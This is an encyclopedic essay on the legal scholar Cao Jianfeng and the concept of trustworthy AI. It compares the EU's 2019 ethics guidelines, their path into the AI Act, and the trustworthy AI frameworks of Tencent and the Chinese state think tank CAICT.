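# Cao Jianfeng on trustworthy AI

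## Cao Jianfeng and the meaning of trustworthy AI

Trustworthy AI (可信AI in Chinese) is artificial intelligence with properties that justify people's trust in it, such as robustness, transparency and accountability. The European Commission's expert group on AI used the phrase in the title of its ethics guidelines in April 2019, and Chinese companies, research institutes and legal scholars have since built their own frameworks around the Chinese term. One of those scholars is Cao Jianfeng (曹建峰), who also publishes as Jeff Cao. He has worked on the law and ethics of AI since at least 2018, for most of that time at Tencent, which makes the messaging app WeChat and is a large developer of AI systems.

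### From Tencent to Shenzhen University

Cao holds a doctorate in law from the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing. According to the Berggruen Institute's profile page *Jianfeng Cao*, he was a research fellow at Tencent Research Institute from 2015 to 2026. He is now an associate professor of law at Shenzhen University and holds a research post at its Institute for Law and Technology.

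The subjects Cao works on have changed with the industry. ChinaFile's *Jeff Cao* (2018), a contributor's biography in an online magazine about China, lists AI governance and ethics, self-driving cars, legal technology, digital intellectual property and data protection. The World Economic Forum's *Jeff Jianfeng Cao*, also from his years at Tencent, adds platform regulation, blockchain and the metaverse. The metaverse no longer appears, and the Berggruen Institute now lists AI safety and governance first, followed by technology ethics and the philosophy of technology.

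He is also a member of the AI ethics and governance committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, vice-chair of the equivalent committee in Shenzhen's AI association, and an expert member of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance. The adviser biographies in *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (roughly, "Shifting risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence"), a Fudan University report by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), also list him as a member of Shenzhen's expert advisory committee on science and technology ethics.

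Cao wrote most of his work on trustworthy AI while employed by Tencent, a company that builds AI. Jason Si (司晓), who heads Tencent Research Institute and has written with Cao, is also a Tencent vice president in charge of the company's industry analysis and policy research, according to CUHK Law's *Jason 个人信息* (2026), a biographical note. The institute's *Tencent AI and ethics* (2020), a set of slides, opens with Tencent's own AI business, which had 70 research scientists and 300 engineers. Their work included face recognition, speech recognition and medical images, all technologies that writers on AI ethics worry about. Tencent also issued four principles of its own, that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable.

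The post gave Cao access that a university lawyer would not usually have. On 3 March 2022, Tencent AI Lab and Tencent Research Institute ran an online forum on trustworthy AI for two outside hosts. According to the programme published by Jiqizhixin (2022), a Chinese AI news site, a senior researcher from the lab and a researcher from the institute presented Tencent's results together. Cao then chaired a round table with a Tsinghua computer scientist, a law scholar from Renmin University and the lab's chief scientist for medical AI. One of their three topics was the state of explainable AI and what the law requires of it.

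The job that gave Cao that access also gave him an interest in the rules he wrote about. When he recommends letting companies design their own controls, this suits Tencent, his employer of eleven years, and the recommendation needs support beyond his own authority. When he recommends something that would cost Tencent money or expose it to claims, readers have less reason to suspect the company's influence. In either case, his argument may be right or wrong. He moved to a university in 2026, but the concern remains because most of the texts that made his name date from before the move.

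### What he wrote, and with whom

The Berggruen Institute credits Cao with dozens of papers and commentaries, and with leading the planning and writing of more than a dozen industry reports. An unsigned Tencent report from those years may contain his prose, but it sets out the position of Tencent's research institute and isn't reliable evidence of his personal view. The texts and contributions most relevant to trustworthy AI are listed below.

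- **2018, contribution to a group discussion:** "China May Become the World's Leader in AI. But at What Cost?", a ChinaFile conversation of 30 July.
- **2019, co-authored with Fang Lingman:** "欧盟人工智能伦理与治理的路径及启示" ("The EU's path in AI ethics and governance, and its lessons"), in the journal *AI-View*.
- **2020, institutional:** *Tencent AI and ethics*, the slides of Tencent Research Institute, dated April, which give the institute as their author.
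- **2023, sole-authored:** "Towards Responsible AI: Trends and Outlook for AI Governance in China", in the *Journal of Shanghai Normal University*.
- **2023, sole-authored:** "迈向可信AI" ("Towards trustworthy AI"), on the governance of generative AI of the ChatGPT type.
- **2024, institutional:** a report on the safety and ethics of large models, which Tencent Research Institute issued in January with the company's Zhuque security lab and its Hunyuan model team.
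- **2026, advisory only:** the Fudan report by Yang and colleagues, dated July, which lists Cao among its expert advisers and not in its writing group.

Cao and Si also published a short piece in *Safety and Global Governance of Generative AI*, a collection from the World Federation of Engineering Organizations (WFEO). It presents value alignment, the effort to make an AI system's behaviour fit human intentions and values, as a way to a healthy "development ecosystem" for large models. A report on responsible generative AI from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, lists Cao under Tencent among many other people, including some from Huawei, Intel and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The list shows that he took part but not which passages, if any, he wrote.

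### Four properties

Trustworthy AI is an umbrella term, so most of its content lies in the properties that a given author puts under it.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working correctly under errors, unusual inputs and attack. A phone with face unlock should open for its owner in dim light and stay locked when a stranger wears glasses designed to fool it. Wang Yuntao (2023), in *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*, a slide deck from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, a state research institute), mentions reports that the company RealAI unlocked 19 phones with what the slides call "confrontation" glasses (the usual English word is "adversarial"). The pattern on the frames shifts the recogniser's measurements of the wearer's face until they match the owner's. A 2023 Chinese standards white paper, quoted in *人工智能法的核心立法目标* (2024) ("The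 core legislative goals of an AI law"), separates two parts of robustness. It uses "reliability" for a system that still runs towards its set goals in adverse conditions, and it puts resistance to malicious attack under network security. A face recogniser can work well in bad light and still be fooled by a deliberate attack.

Transparency means disclosing what a system is, what it is for, what data it uses and what its limits are. A shop's chatbot is transparent if customers learn at the start that they are talking to a machine, that it handles returns but not warranties, and that the shop keeps the conversation for thirty days. Developers also provide data cards and model cards for specialists, which are standard sheets that describe a dataset or a model. Yang and colleagues list both among the remedies for opaque algorithms.

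Explainability is the ability to give a person a reason they can understand for a particular output. If a bank's software rejects a loan application, the applicant has an explanation when they learn that a short credit history and two missed payments led to the decision. They can then correct an error, or wait a year and apply again. The bank could disclose the origin of all its training data and the model's overall error rate without explaining this refusal. Banks also sometimes give every applicant a clear reason without disclosing that software made the decision.

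Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation has to answer for a system's effects. When a camera misreads a number plate and the wrong driver gets a parking fine, the system is accountable if a named office has to look at the photograph, cancel the fine and return the money. Yang and colleagues explain why this often fails with AI. Data suppliers, developers, platforms, the organisation that deploys the system and its users all contribute to the result, so each can blame the others and leave the injured person without a remedy. They propose a clear chain of responsibility, stored logs, audits, certification and a rule that a human being is ultimately responsible in high-risk settings. The logs are important because accountability is hard to enforce without a record of what the system did.

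People who call for trustworthy AI can want quite different things from a developer. Cheng and Peng (2023), in *Research on the Construction of Trusted AI Standards System*, require explainability, non-discrimination and data security, only one of which is among the four items above.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of a system that determines whether it warrants trust for a particular task. A driver who trusts a navigation app follows its directions without checking them, and the app is trustworthy for that driver if it finds good routes on the roads where the driver uses it. People sometimes follow bad apps down closed roads, or refuse to use good ones because of a single wrong turn years ago. A company can also raise trust with a friendly voice and a good advertising campaign without improving the system.

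Trusting an AI system too much is as much a failure as trusting it too little. Yang and colleagues observe that opacity can lead people to trust a system excessively in high-risk settings, whereas the usual worry is that people will shun what they cannot understand. They also discuss drivers who must be ready to take over from a self-driving system. The more reliable the system is, the less alert the driver becomes and the worse the driver handles a takeover. This is a problem for treating trustworthiness as a property of the machine alone, because improving the car can make the car and driver together less safe in the few seconds after a failure.

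Better engineering does not automatically bring trust either. Hu, Chen and Liu (2024), in *The Trust Construction of Large Language Models*, state in their abstract that public trust in AI has not risen markedly despite industry's extensive technical work on trustworthy AI. If they are right, there are at least two possible explanations. The work may not have made the systems much more trustworthy, or it may have done so in ways the public cannot see. These problems need different remedies, and a survey of public trust would not be enough to tell which one applies. Hu and colleagues want a "cognitive" trust that rests on effective supervision, with explainability at its centre. On that view, people should trust a language model because someone competent is checking it, not because its answers sound confident.

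A more basic objection is that "trustworthy AI" makes no sense, because a machine is the wrong kind of thing to trust. Someone who lends money to a friend expects the friend to recognise an obligation and feels betrayed if the friend disappears, whereas someone who crosses a bridge only expects it to hold. Wang and Liu argue in *How is “Trust” Between Humans and Machines Possible?* that what people call trust in AI is like relying on the bridge. It is functional reliance, which rests on expected performance. But people do not experience it that way, they argue. People cannot see how the system works and they project feelings onto it, so reliance turns into a false sense of security. When harm follows, the system cannot take the blame because it is not a moral agent, and the human chain of responsibility is fragmented. Wang and Liu would repair this through "meaningful human control", which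 requires that the system respond to human values and moral reasons, and that its actions be traceable to people who bear responsibility.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Serve as Trustee?*, He Li (2023) defends the concept of trustworthy AI. Critics say that AI cannot meet the conditions for being trusted, and earlier defenders tried to preserve the concept by grading AI systems or dividing trust into layers. He Li finds those defences weak because they share the critics' model of trust, which starts from the person who trusts and from relations between people. He Li instead starts from the AI system and asks which traits make it trustworthy.

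This answers part of the objection. If "trustworthy" means only that a system has properties that justify relying on it, the phrase is coherent and does not require anyone to believe that software can keep a promise. But the critics' point about blame still holds under this definition. Robustness gives people a reason to rely on a system, and transparency and explainability help them find out whether they have such a reason, but none of these properties makes anyone answerable to an injured person. Accountability does, but it makes a person or an organisation answerable rather than the machine, and people and organisations could already be trusted in the fuller sense.

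### What 可信 covers

The Chinese term blurs some of this. In 可信, the character 可 means "can" or "worth", and 信 means "believe" or "trust". In ordinary Chinese the word describes a believable witness or a credible source, and in computing it has long been used to translate "trusted" in "trusted computing", a family of hardware security techniques. English versions of 可信AI therefore vary. CSET, an American think tank, used "trustworthy" in its translation of the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 document that CAICT co-wrote, while Cheng and Peng used "Trusted" in their own English title. Taken literally, "trusted AI" means that people trust it, which a survey could confirm, while "trustworthy AI" means that they would be right to, which requires tests of the system and some knowledge of who is accountable for it.

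Chinese scholars who need to distinguish trustworthiness from trust use a longer form of 可信. Hu and colleagues contrast 信任 (trust) with 可信任 (worthy of trust), and He Li uses the abstract noun 可信任性 (trustworthiness). The shorter 可信 doesn't make the distinction, so a reader has to work out from context whether an author means the system's merits or the public's confidence in it.

Recent legal writing also applies the word to more than the technology itself. Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, an article on the purpose of AI legislation, calls for trustworthy algorithms, data, actors and governance. Wang Yi argues that law builds trust in a society by fixing rights and duties and offering remedies, so an AI statute should take trustworthiness as its central purpose. In this view, trustworthiness should coordinate efficiency, safety and innovation rather than compete with them as a fourth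 value.

This view is partly right, because people who use a hospital's diagnostic software rely on the hospital and its regulator at least as much as on the code. But it also makes the word "trustworthy" less useful for settling disputes. If a safety test would delay a product by six months, a developer can call the early release trustworthy because the company stands behind it, and a regulator can call the delay trustworthy because the test is thorough. Someone still has to decide how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

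## The European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines and Cao's reading of them

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and asked it for two documents, one on ethics and one on policy and investment. The group published the first, the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, on 8 April 2019. The guidelines are voluntary and address people and organisations, other than consumers, that develop, deploy or use AI. Cao and his co-author Fang Lingman wrote about the European approach later that year, when the EU still had no law specifically for AI.

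### From three components to a list of questions

The Expert Group said that trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. It listed ethics separately from law because laws can lag behind technology or be poorly suited to an issue. It called for both social and technical robustness because a system can do harm even when everyone involved means well.

The group then drew four ethical principles from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, openness about what a system does and why). Nobody can build software from principles this general. As Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, explains, the Commission wanted a text that practitioners could use, so the group derived seven requirements from the four principles:

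1. Human agency and oversight, including fundamental rights.
2. Technical robustness and safety.
3. Privacy and data governance, including the quality of data and access to it.
4. Transparency, which covers traceability, explainability and communication with users.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, including accessibility.
6. Societal and environmental wellbeing, including effects on democracy.
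7. Accountability, which covers audits, the reporting of negative effects, trade-offs and redress.

The last chapter turns each requirement into questions for developers. The requirement of technical robustness and safety, for example, comes mainly from the principle of prevention of harm. For a company selling software that ranks job applicants, the principle alone gives little guidance beyond not harming the applicants. The requirement divides that aim into four parts, and the assessment list has questions on each.

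- **Resilience to attack and security:** Has the company worked out how someone might attack the system, and how it behaves in unexpected situations? An applicant might hide keywords in white text on a white page.
- **Fallback plan and general safety:** What happens when something goes wrong? The software could pass a CV it cannot read to a human recruiter instead of giving it a low score.
- **Accuracy:** How accurate does the system need to be for this use, how does the company measure that, and what harm do wrong predictions cause?
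- **Reliability and reproducibility:** Does the company test whether the system meets its goals under different conditions? The same CV should get the same score as a PDF and as a Word file.

An engineer can work with these questions, but the list doesn't define what counts as a good enough answer. It doesn't limit how many good applicants the software may reject, and a company can truthfully report that it assessed possible attacks after one afternoon or six months of testing. The company also doesn't have to show its answers to anyone outside. A careful company would probably find problems by answering the questions, but it's also possible to fill in the form without checking much.

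The requirements can also conflict. To check whether its software disadvantages an ethnic minority, the company may need to know which applicants belong to that minority, and many applicants would rather not say. The Guidelines allow developers to weigh requirements against one another, except where absolute rights such as human dignity are at stake. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form". This is one of the strictest provisions in the text, but the developer still decides whether an acceptable trade-off exists.

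### Fifty-two experts and a short deadline

The Commission picked 52 experts from 28 countries, including philosophers, lawyers, computer scientists, company representatives, trade unionists and consumer advocates. Smuha, who coordinated the group at the Commission, reports that they had nine months and met in person nine times. They worked by consensus, so neither companies nor consumer groups could outvote the other. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did.

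The group released a draft on 18 December 2018 and opened it to comment for six weeks. More than 500 people and organisations responded. Many complained that the draft mixed up law and ethics, which might suggest that a company could meet its legal obligations by adopting good principles. The group asked a small legal task force to remove that impression, and "lawful" and "ethical" became separate components. Commenters also wanted help with conflicts between requirements, which led to the passage on trade-offs. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) describes the final version as keeping many of the draft's core elements in a more streamlined framework.

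The draft had aimed at trustworthy AI "made in Europe", which respondents found too narrow because Europeans also use systems from elsewhere. The final framework instead covers AI used in Europe, wherever its developer is based, so it is relevant to a Chinese company with European customers.

Members argued until the last hour of the last meeting about artificial general intelligence (machines that could learn any intellectual task a human can) and about machines that make and act on their own moral judgements. Most accepted that long-term risks deserve study, but members could not agree on whether these two counted as such risks.

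The group was also uneasy about releasing the assessment list. It had planned to try the questions on a few real uses first but did not have time before the deadline, so it proposed a public pilot after publication. According to AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019), the Commission launched the pilot as the group released its policy recommendations. The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019 and collected feedback through an online survey, interviews with practitioners and a discussion forum. The group published a revised version, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, in July 2020.

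### Cao and Fang in 2019

Cao and Fang's article appeared during this period. Web searches turn up neither its text nor any other piece in which Cao discusses the Guidelines, so it is unclear what Cao and Fang praised, doubted or recommended to China. The word "lessons" in the title shows only that they were looking for lessons to draw.

In 2019, a Chinese scholar could have concluded from the European example that a government should issue voluntary guidelines for a new technology, test them with industry and hold off on binding rules, or that voluntary guidelines are a stage on the way to legislation. There was already evidence for the second conclusion. In its policy recommendations of June 2019, the Expert Group called for exploring binding regulation, and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days. A company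 such as Tencent would have had reason to prefer the first conclusion.

The subject was also relevant to Chinese policy. In May 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles that use the same concept of trustworthy AI. Smuha notes that the following month China joined other G20 countries in a declaration supporting principles drawn from the OECD's.

### The charge of ethics washing

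"Ethics washing" means adopting ethical principles to avoid binding regulation. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who sat on the Expert Group, made the charge in a newspaper commentary within days of the Guidelines' publication. In the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls the Guidelines a compromise he is not proud of, but the best text on the subject in the world.

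Part of his complaint was that trustworthy AI is "conceptual nonsense", an objection also made by critics who say that a machine is the wrong kind of thing to trust. He argued that robust AI would only make an untrustworthy company better at behaving badly. The Expert Group had heard a version of this objection during the consultation, and it replied in a paragraph of the final text, which applies "trustworthy" to the people and organisations around a system as well as to the software. By that definition, good software used by a bad company isn't trustworthy AI. But the text is voluntary, so it gives nobody the power to stop the company from using the label.

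Metzinger also complained about how the text came to be so mild. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. Other members objected to the phrase and to the word "non-negotiable", and the published text has a section on "critical concerns" instead. He saw the influence of industry in this, and argued that companies cultivate ethical debates to delay effective regulation.

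Smuha's account gives some reason to doubt the industry explanation. She writes that on the most controversial points, the divisions often did not follow the lines between companies, academics and civil society. But her examples are artificial general intelligence and a proposed principle of beneficence, and she doesn't mention the red lines, so her evidence doesn't quite address that explanation. Metzinger's signing of the document isn't strong evidence against him either, since people often sign compromises they dislike.

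Smuha is more persuasive on regulation. She thought the experts shouldn't be blamed for writing non-binding guidelines, because the Commission had asked for them. Many EU laws already applied to AI, the Commission was speeding up its review of several of them, and nobody had announced a moratorium on new ones. The experts' policy recommendations also proposed considering mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for systems that could significantly affect people's lives. She argued that the voluntary guidelines would inform the law rather than replace it, but in August 2019 this was still a forecast, and she had an interest in defending a process she had coordinated.

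### Which requirements became duties

The Commission proposed an AI Act in April 2021, and it became law on 1 August 2024 (Lin, 2025, *歐盟《人工智慧法》之制度設計、規範內涵與治理侷限*, an article on the Act's design and limits). The Act's preamble names the Guidelines and lists their seven requirements as non-binding principles. Burri (2022) had already described this process in the subtitle of *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, "Fuzzy Ethics Diffuse into ...".

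The AI Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on high-risk systems, requires disclosure for some others and leaves most AI alone. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate rules. The Act is much narrower in scope than the Guidelines, which covered all AI.

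Article 15 of the Act turns the robustness questions into legal requirements for the company that ranks job applicants. Its software must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and the instructions must state the accuracy figures. The software must also cope with errors and faults, if necessary through a backup plan, and resist manipulated inputs and corrupted training data. The 2019 list covers largely the same topics. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for smaller firms).

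The Act has some of the same weakness as the 2019 guidelines. It does not quantify "appropriate" and relies on technical standards to make the term precise. Däubler (2024), a German labour lawyer, warns in *《欧盟人工智能法案》的背景、主要内容与评价* that vague provisions could make the Act hard to apply and that its demands may overburden small firms. A provider of recruitment software also carries out its own conformity assessment, much as it would have answered the 2019 questions itself, but it must now sign a declaration that the system complies and keep it available to the authorities for ten years.

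The other requirements fared unevenly:

| Requirement in the Guidelines | Main duties in the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to oversee and stop high-risk systems | Delayed |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems; adversarial testing for the most powerful general-purpose models | Delayed for high-risk systems; in force for models since August 2025 |
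| Privacy and data governance | Quality rules for the data behind high-risk systems | Delayed, though the EU's data protection law already applies |
| Transparency | Logs and instructions for high-risk systems; summaries of models' training data; notice that a user is talking to a machine | Delayed for high-risk systems; summaries since August 2025; notice since August 2026 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in the data behind high-risk systems | Delayed |
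| Societal and environmental wellbeing | Mostly voluntary codes; energy figures in the documentation of general-purpose models | Energy figures since August 2025 |
| Accountability | Quality management, conformity assessment and incident reports for high-risk systems | Delayed |

Xu and Hu (2026), in *欧盟人工智能监管体制研究报告* (a report for Chinese companies on how the EU regulates AI), write that the EU's bans on social scoring, emotion recognition at work and some remote biometric identification took effect first, on 2 February 2025. The rules for general-purpose models followed in August 2025. They require providers to disclose what their training data consists of and to respect machine-readable signals that authors use to refuse copying of their work.

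Under the Act as adopted, most duties for uses such as recruitment would have begun on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to 16 months so that the standards and tools would be ready first. Xu and Hu also mention strong industry resistance to the costs. The member states' position of March 2026 set the new dates at 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A June 2026 amendment then postponed both groups of duties, according to East China University of Political Science and Law (2026), in *欧盟《人工智能法》合规与风险防控研究报告* (a compliance guide for Chinese firms). Two months earlier, Rodriguez Müller, André and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the path to trust and excellence*, a brief by Commission researchers, had described the EU's approach as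 "consolidated", even though the law's largest set of duties has yet to start.

If companies hoped the Guidelines would prevent binding rules, they were disappointed. The EU now has a law with fines, and it covers most of the seven requirements in some form. It is harder to show that the Guidelines helped bring it about. The preamble shows that the legislators considered them, and the robustness article closely follows the Guidelines' list. But von der Leyen promised an AI law before the pilot had finished, and the EU already regulated product safety through conformity assessments, so it might have passed a similar law without the Guidelines.

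Metzinger's red lines had mixed fortunes too. Social scoring is now illegal, while the Act exempts military AI altogether, lethal autonomous weapons included.

His point about time has held up better. Under the March 2026 dates, the Act will not require sellers of recruitment software to make their products robust until eight years and eight months after the Guidelines appeared. The Guidelines are not much to blame for the latest part of that delay, which came after the law had passed. By then, industry was attacking the law directly. Xu and Hu quote Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of DigitalEurope, a trade association, who complained that companies would have to spend their money on lawyers instead of AI engineers.

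## Trustworthy AI frameworks from Tencent and other Chinese bodies

According to an undated web page from Tencent Research Institute, Pony Ma (马化腾), Tencent's chairman and chief executive, proposed that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable, and Jason Si then worked out what these four principles should cover. Si also supplied the English acronym ARCC, pronounced "ark", because an "ethical ark" would keep AI's development healthy, as Noah's ark had preserved civilisation. Neither that page nor the institute's April 2020 slides mention Cao.

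### What the four words cover

The names don't clearly indicate what they cover. In the Tencent Research Institute slides, "available" means that as many people as possible should benefit from AI, and it also covers human dignity, rights and cultural diversity. Tencent's position on discrimination is under this heading too, in a passage that calls for accurate, up-to-date and representative data and lists audits and ethical reviews as possible checks.

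"Reliable" comes closest to robustness. AI should withstand cyberattacks, and developers should test it until it meets reasonable expectations. The principle also covers privacy and "digital, physical, and social" security. The institute's web page has "political security" in place of "social", a term that in Chinese official usage includes the security of the political system. The institute doesn't explain in either text what this would require of a product.

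"Comprehensible" covers transparency and explainability. Users should know an AI system's purpose, function, limits and impact, and be able to challenge its decisions and obtain a remedy for harm.

"Controllable" means that people keep effective control of AI and take responsibility for it. The benefits must substantially outweigh the risks, and the risks must be controllable. In one line of the slides, Tencent's institute also calls for precautions so that any future artificial general intelligence or superintelligence serves humanity. The EU's Expert Group had argued about such systems until its last meeting.

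The slides don't identify which human takes responsibility. A Chinese article on the news site Huanqiu is a little more specific, because its definition of "controllable" includes deciding who is responsible for an AI system's decisions. If an AI system misreads a medical scan, the responsible party could be the software company, the hospital or the doctor, and the principle doesn't help to choose between them.

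### Different audiences and ethics by design

The slides' most practical idea is that different audiences need different degrees of transparency. Suppose a hospital uses software to look for tumours in lung scans. A patient mainly needs to know that software analysed the scan, what it found and what it can miss. The radiologist needs the suspicious area marked on the image and the error rates for that type of scan, and a regulator may want the test data and logs. Publishing the complete algorithm would help few of them. The institute therefore recommends explaining particular decisions "where appropriate" instead of disclosing every step of the computation.

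This is sensible, but the slides also list intellectual property, technical features, the audience's technical literacy, data privacy and safety as considerations for developers. Intellectual property can be a reason to give a patient no answer at all, rather than a simpler one suited to their technical literacy. The slides don't rank these considerations or name anyone outside the company to weigh them. A company could therefore withhold information that a patient needs to challenge a diagnosis, even though the same principle includes the right to challenge it.

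"Ethics by design" extends privacy by design, the practice of building privacy protection into a product from the start. In the slides, the idea covers digital wellbeing, personal rights, fairness and people's control over information, and its stated aim is "value-aligned" AI. The only technique mentioned is federated learning, which trains a shared model on data that stays on separate phones or in separate hospitals. That can protect privacy but does little for wellbeing, since a video app could train its recommendations this way and still keep teenagers up late.

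The institute's web page has a narrower version, in which ethics by design is only a way to achieve fairness. Neither version sets out a procedure, such as a review before launch by someone with the power to stop it. However, the page calls ethics "just the beginning" and goes on to standards, regulations, criminal law and international law, so the institute did not present ethics as a replacement for law.

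### Tencent's current principles

Tencent now has five "Responsible AI Principles". Under these principles, AI should serve humanity, in line with the company's "Tech for Good" mission. The company says it manages privacy, data security, fairness and misuse, and has a system for finding and handling risks during development, deployment and operation. It also promises to tell users about AI's limits and to work with others on technical standards.

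The new text has more about management than the 2020 slides. It adds safety red lines and emergency response, and it mostly describes what Tencent does, whereas the slides described what AI should be. That should make it easier to check, because whether a company has an emergency procedure is a matter of fact. But Tencent doesn't list the red lines or publish any results there.

The five principles also omit much of what the slides offered individuals. They include no right to challenge a decision, no remedy for people harmed by AI and no statement that humans are responsible for AI. The fourth principle promises "clear explanations or identifiers", but these concern what AI can and cannot do, so it does not promise applicants an explanation of why software rejected them. The principles also drop the line about superintelligence.

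Tencent may not have abandoned these commitments. It doesn't mention the four older principles on the page or say that the five replace them, and it may deal with complaints and remedies elsewhere. Still, the current principles alone give people less to hold the company to than the slides do.

### The 2021 white paper

CAICT wrote its *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* with JD Explore Academy, a research body of the online retailer JD. They published it on 9 July 2021, and an English translation followed within seven weeks, according to CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese AI White Papers*. MacroPolo (2021), an American research group on China's economy, described CAICT as an influential government think tank that often represents the position of the ministry above it.

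The preface, in the translation by CSET, begins with Xi Jinping's call in 2018 for AI to be secure, reliable and controllable. It then names stability, explainability and fairness as the concerns that all parties share. The framework has five groups of properties:

- reliability and controllability
- transparency and explainability
- data protection
- clear responsibility
- diversity and inclusion

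Besides engineering measures, the white paper recommends more Chinese legislation on trustworthy AI, commercial insurance for AI, and caution in research on artificial general intelligence.

Wang Yuntao of CAICT later presented the framework in slides that also described the problem it was meant to solve. AI principles had multiplied, with 84 documents in one compendium, and Wang wrote, "It's hard to get programmers to solve ethical problems!" He mentioned the suspicion that companies use ethics for "moral whitewashing". He also reported that some face recognition apps photographed users' whole bodies without notice, and that experts were advising people to get dressed before using them.

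CAICT assigned tasks to each stage of a system's life. During planning and design, for example, a company whose software ranks job applicants would make sure a human could take over, assess the risks in its data, design for security and fairness, and decide who is responsible for what. During development and testing, it would protect the model against attack, use a sufficiently broad sample of applicants and keep records of training. Once the software was in use, the company would monitor it, tell applicants that it uses AI, take complaints and have a way to pay compensation.

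The framework includes tests or reviews of security, robustness, reproducibility, explainability, traceability, fairness and data handling. For the underlying technology, Wang Yuntao borrows "four rulers" from the computer scientist Tao Dacheng: stability, interpretability, privacy protection and fairness. Stability here means resistance to malicious attack, which is only part of robustness. The four don't include accountability, perhaps because a laboratory can't measure whether a company will compensate an injured person. The slides give no pass marks for the tests, so like the European assessment list, they don't specify how much bias is too much.

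One of CAICT's two worked cases concerns synthetic video. The developer should add a visible label for viewers and a hidden watermark that lets regulators trace the source, and the platform should look for unlabeled synthetic videos.

The other case is about "information cocoons", which form when a recommendation system keeps showing people what they already like. Wang Yuntao suggests giving users a way to reject recommendations and deliberately showing them other categories. But few users report what they dislike, so the system would also treat items people saw but didn't click as evidence of dislike. This may well make recommendations more varied, but it also requires the company to record more of what each person does, which is hard to reconcile with the framework's concern for privacy.

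### The three frameworks side by side

The table compares the original texts: the 2019 Guidelines, Tencent's 2020 slides and the 2021 white paper with CAICT's later presentation of it.

| | The Guidelines | Tencent principles | CAICT white paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Questions on attacks, fallback plans, accuracy and reproducibility | Protection against cyberattacks; testing to "reasonable expectations" | Tasks from design to operation; tests of security, robustness and reproducibility |
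| Transparency | Traceability, explainability and communication with users | Depends on the audience; explanations of decisions "where appropriate" | Explanations of algorithms and functions; notice that a system uses AI |
| Accountability | Audits, reports of negative effects, redress | Human responsibility; a right to challenge decisions; remedies for harm | Assigned responsibilities, logs, complaints, compensation |
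| Fundamental rights | The starting point, drawn from the EU Charter and human rights law | Dignity, privacy, expression and non-discrimination, with no legal instrument behind them | No separate heading; data protection, fairness and user rights |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; developers assess themselves | None in the slides; audits and ethical reviews only as possibilities | None of its own; recommends legislation and insurance |

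The frameworks are similar on robustness and differ most on fundamental rights. The Expert Group started from rights that Europeans already had in law and used them to develop engineering requirements. CAICT started from the properties of a system, and its framework covers rights mainly where a property such as data protection also serves them. Tencent lists more rights than one might expect from a company, but users couldn't enforce the list in court.

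China also has binding rules outside these frameworks, so the last row could mislead readers. The government's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. CAICT's January 2026 report, *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (["Blue book on AI safety governance"]), describes a Chinese system of algorithm filing, safety assessments and enforcement campaigns.

By then, CAICT listed visible and hidden labels as compliance steps for companies, along with a safety assessment and filing before launching a generative AI service. Wang Yuntao had recommended labels in slides three years earlier.

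### From trustworthy to safe and responsible

Cao's documented connection with CAICT's work is a contribution to the World Internet Conference's *Developing Responsible Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), whose seven editors all came from CAICT. The report surveys what generative AI can do, the problems it brings and how governments and companies have responded. It puts the Guidelines' seven requirements alongside China's 2019 principles and 2021 ethical norms, which contain 18 specific requirements.

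Some of the report's concerns resemble Tencent's "available" principle. For instance, more than 420 million people speak Arabic, but there is little Arabic text for training models, so Arabic speakers may get worse systems. The report also gives an outside view of Tencent's own governance, listing it among companies that have AI principles and companies working on governance tools, but not among its examples of companies with ethics committees. Those examples aren't exhaustive, so Tencent may have had one. In 2026, CAICT did name Tencent as a company with an organisation for AI safety governance.

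That 2026 report builds explicitly on the 2021 white paper. CAICT still wants AI to be explainable, especially in medicine, finance, justice and self-driving cars, and to be controlled throughout a system's life. In mine scheduling, for example, a model must give its confidence and the main factors behind its output, and the decision is then checked against a separate set of safety rules.

The main change in CAICT's new framework is that it separates the developer of a model from those who deploy and use it, and sets out management and technical measures for each. The white paper covered a system's design, development and operation as if one company were in charge throughout. The separation fits the industry better, because a bank that builds a service on someone else's model often doesn't know what data went into it, and CAICT observes that the bank can only add filters or its own knowledge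 base afterwards. However, the measures for companies no longer include compensation, which matters more as the chain of suppliers grows.

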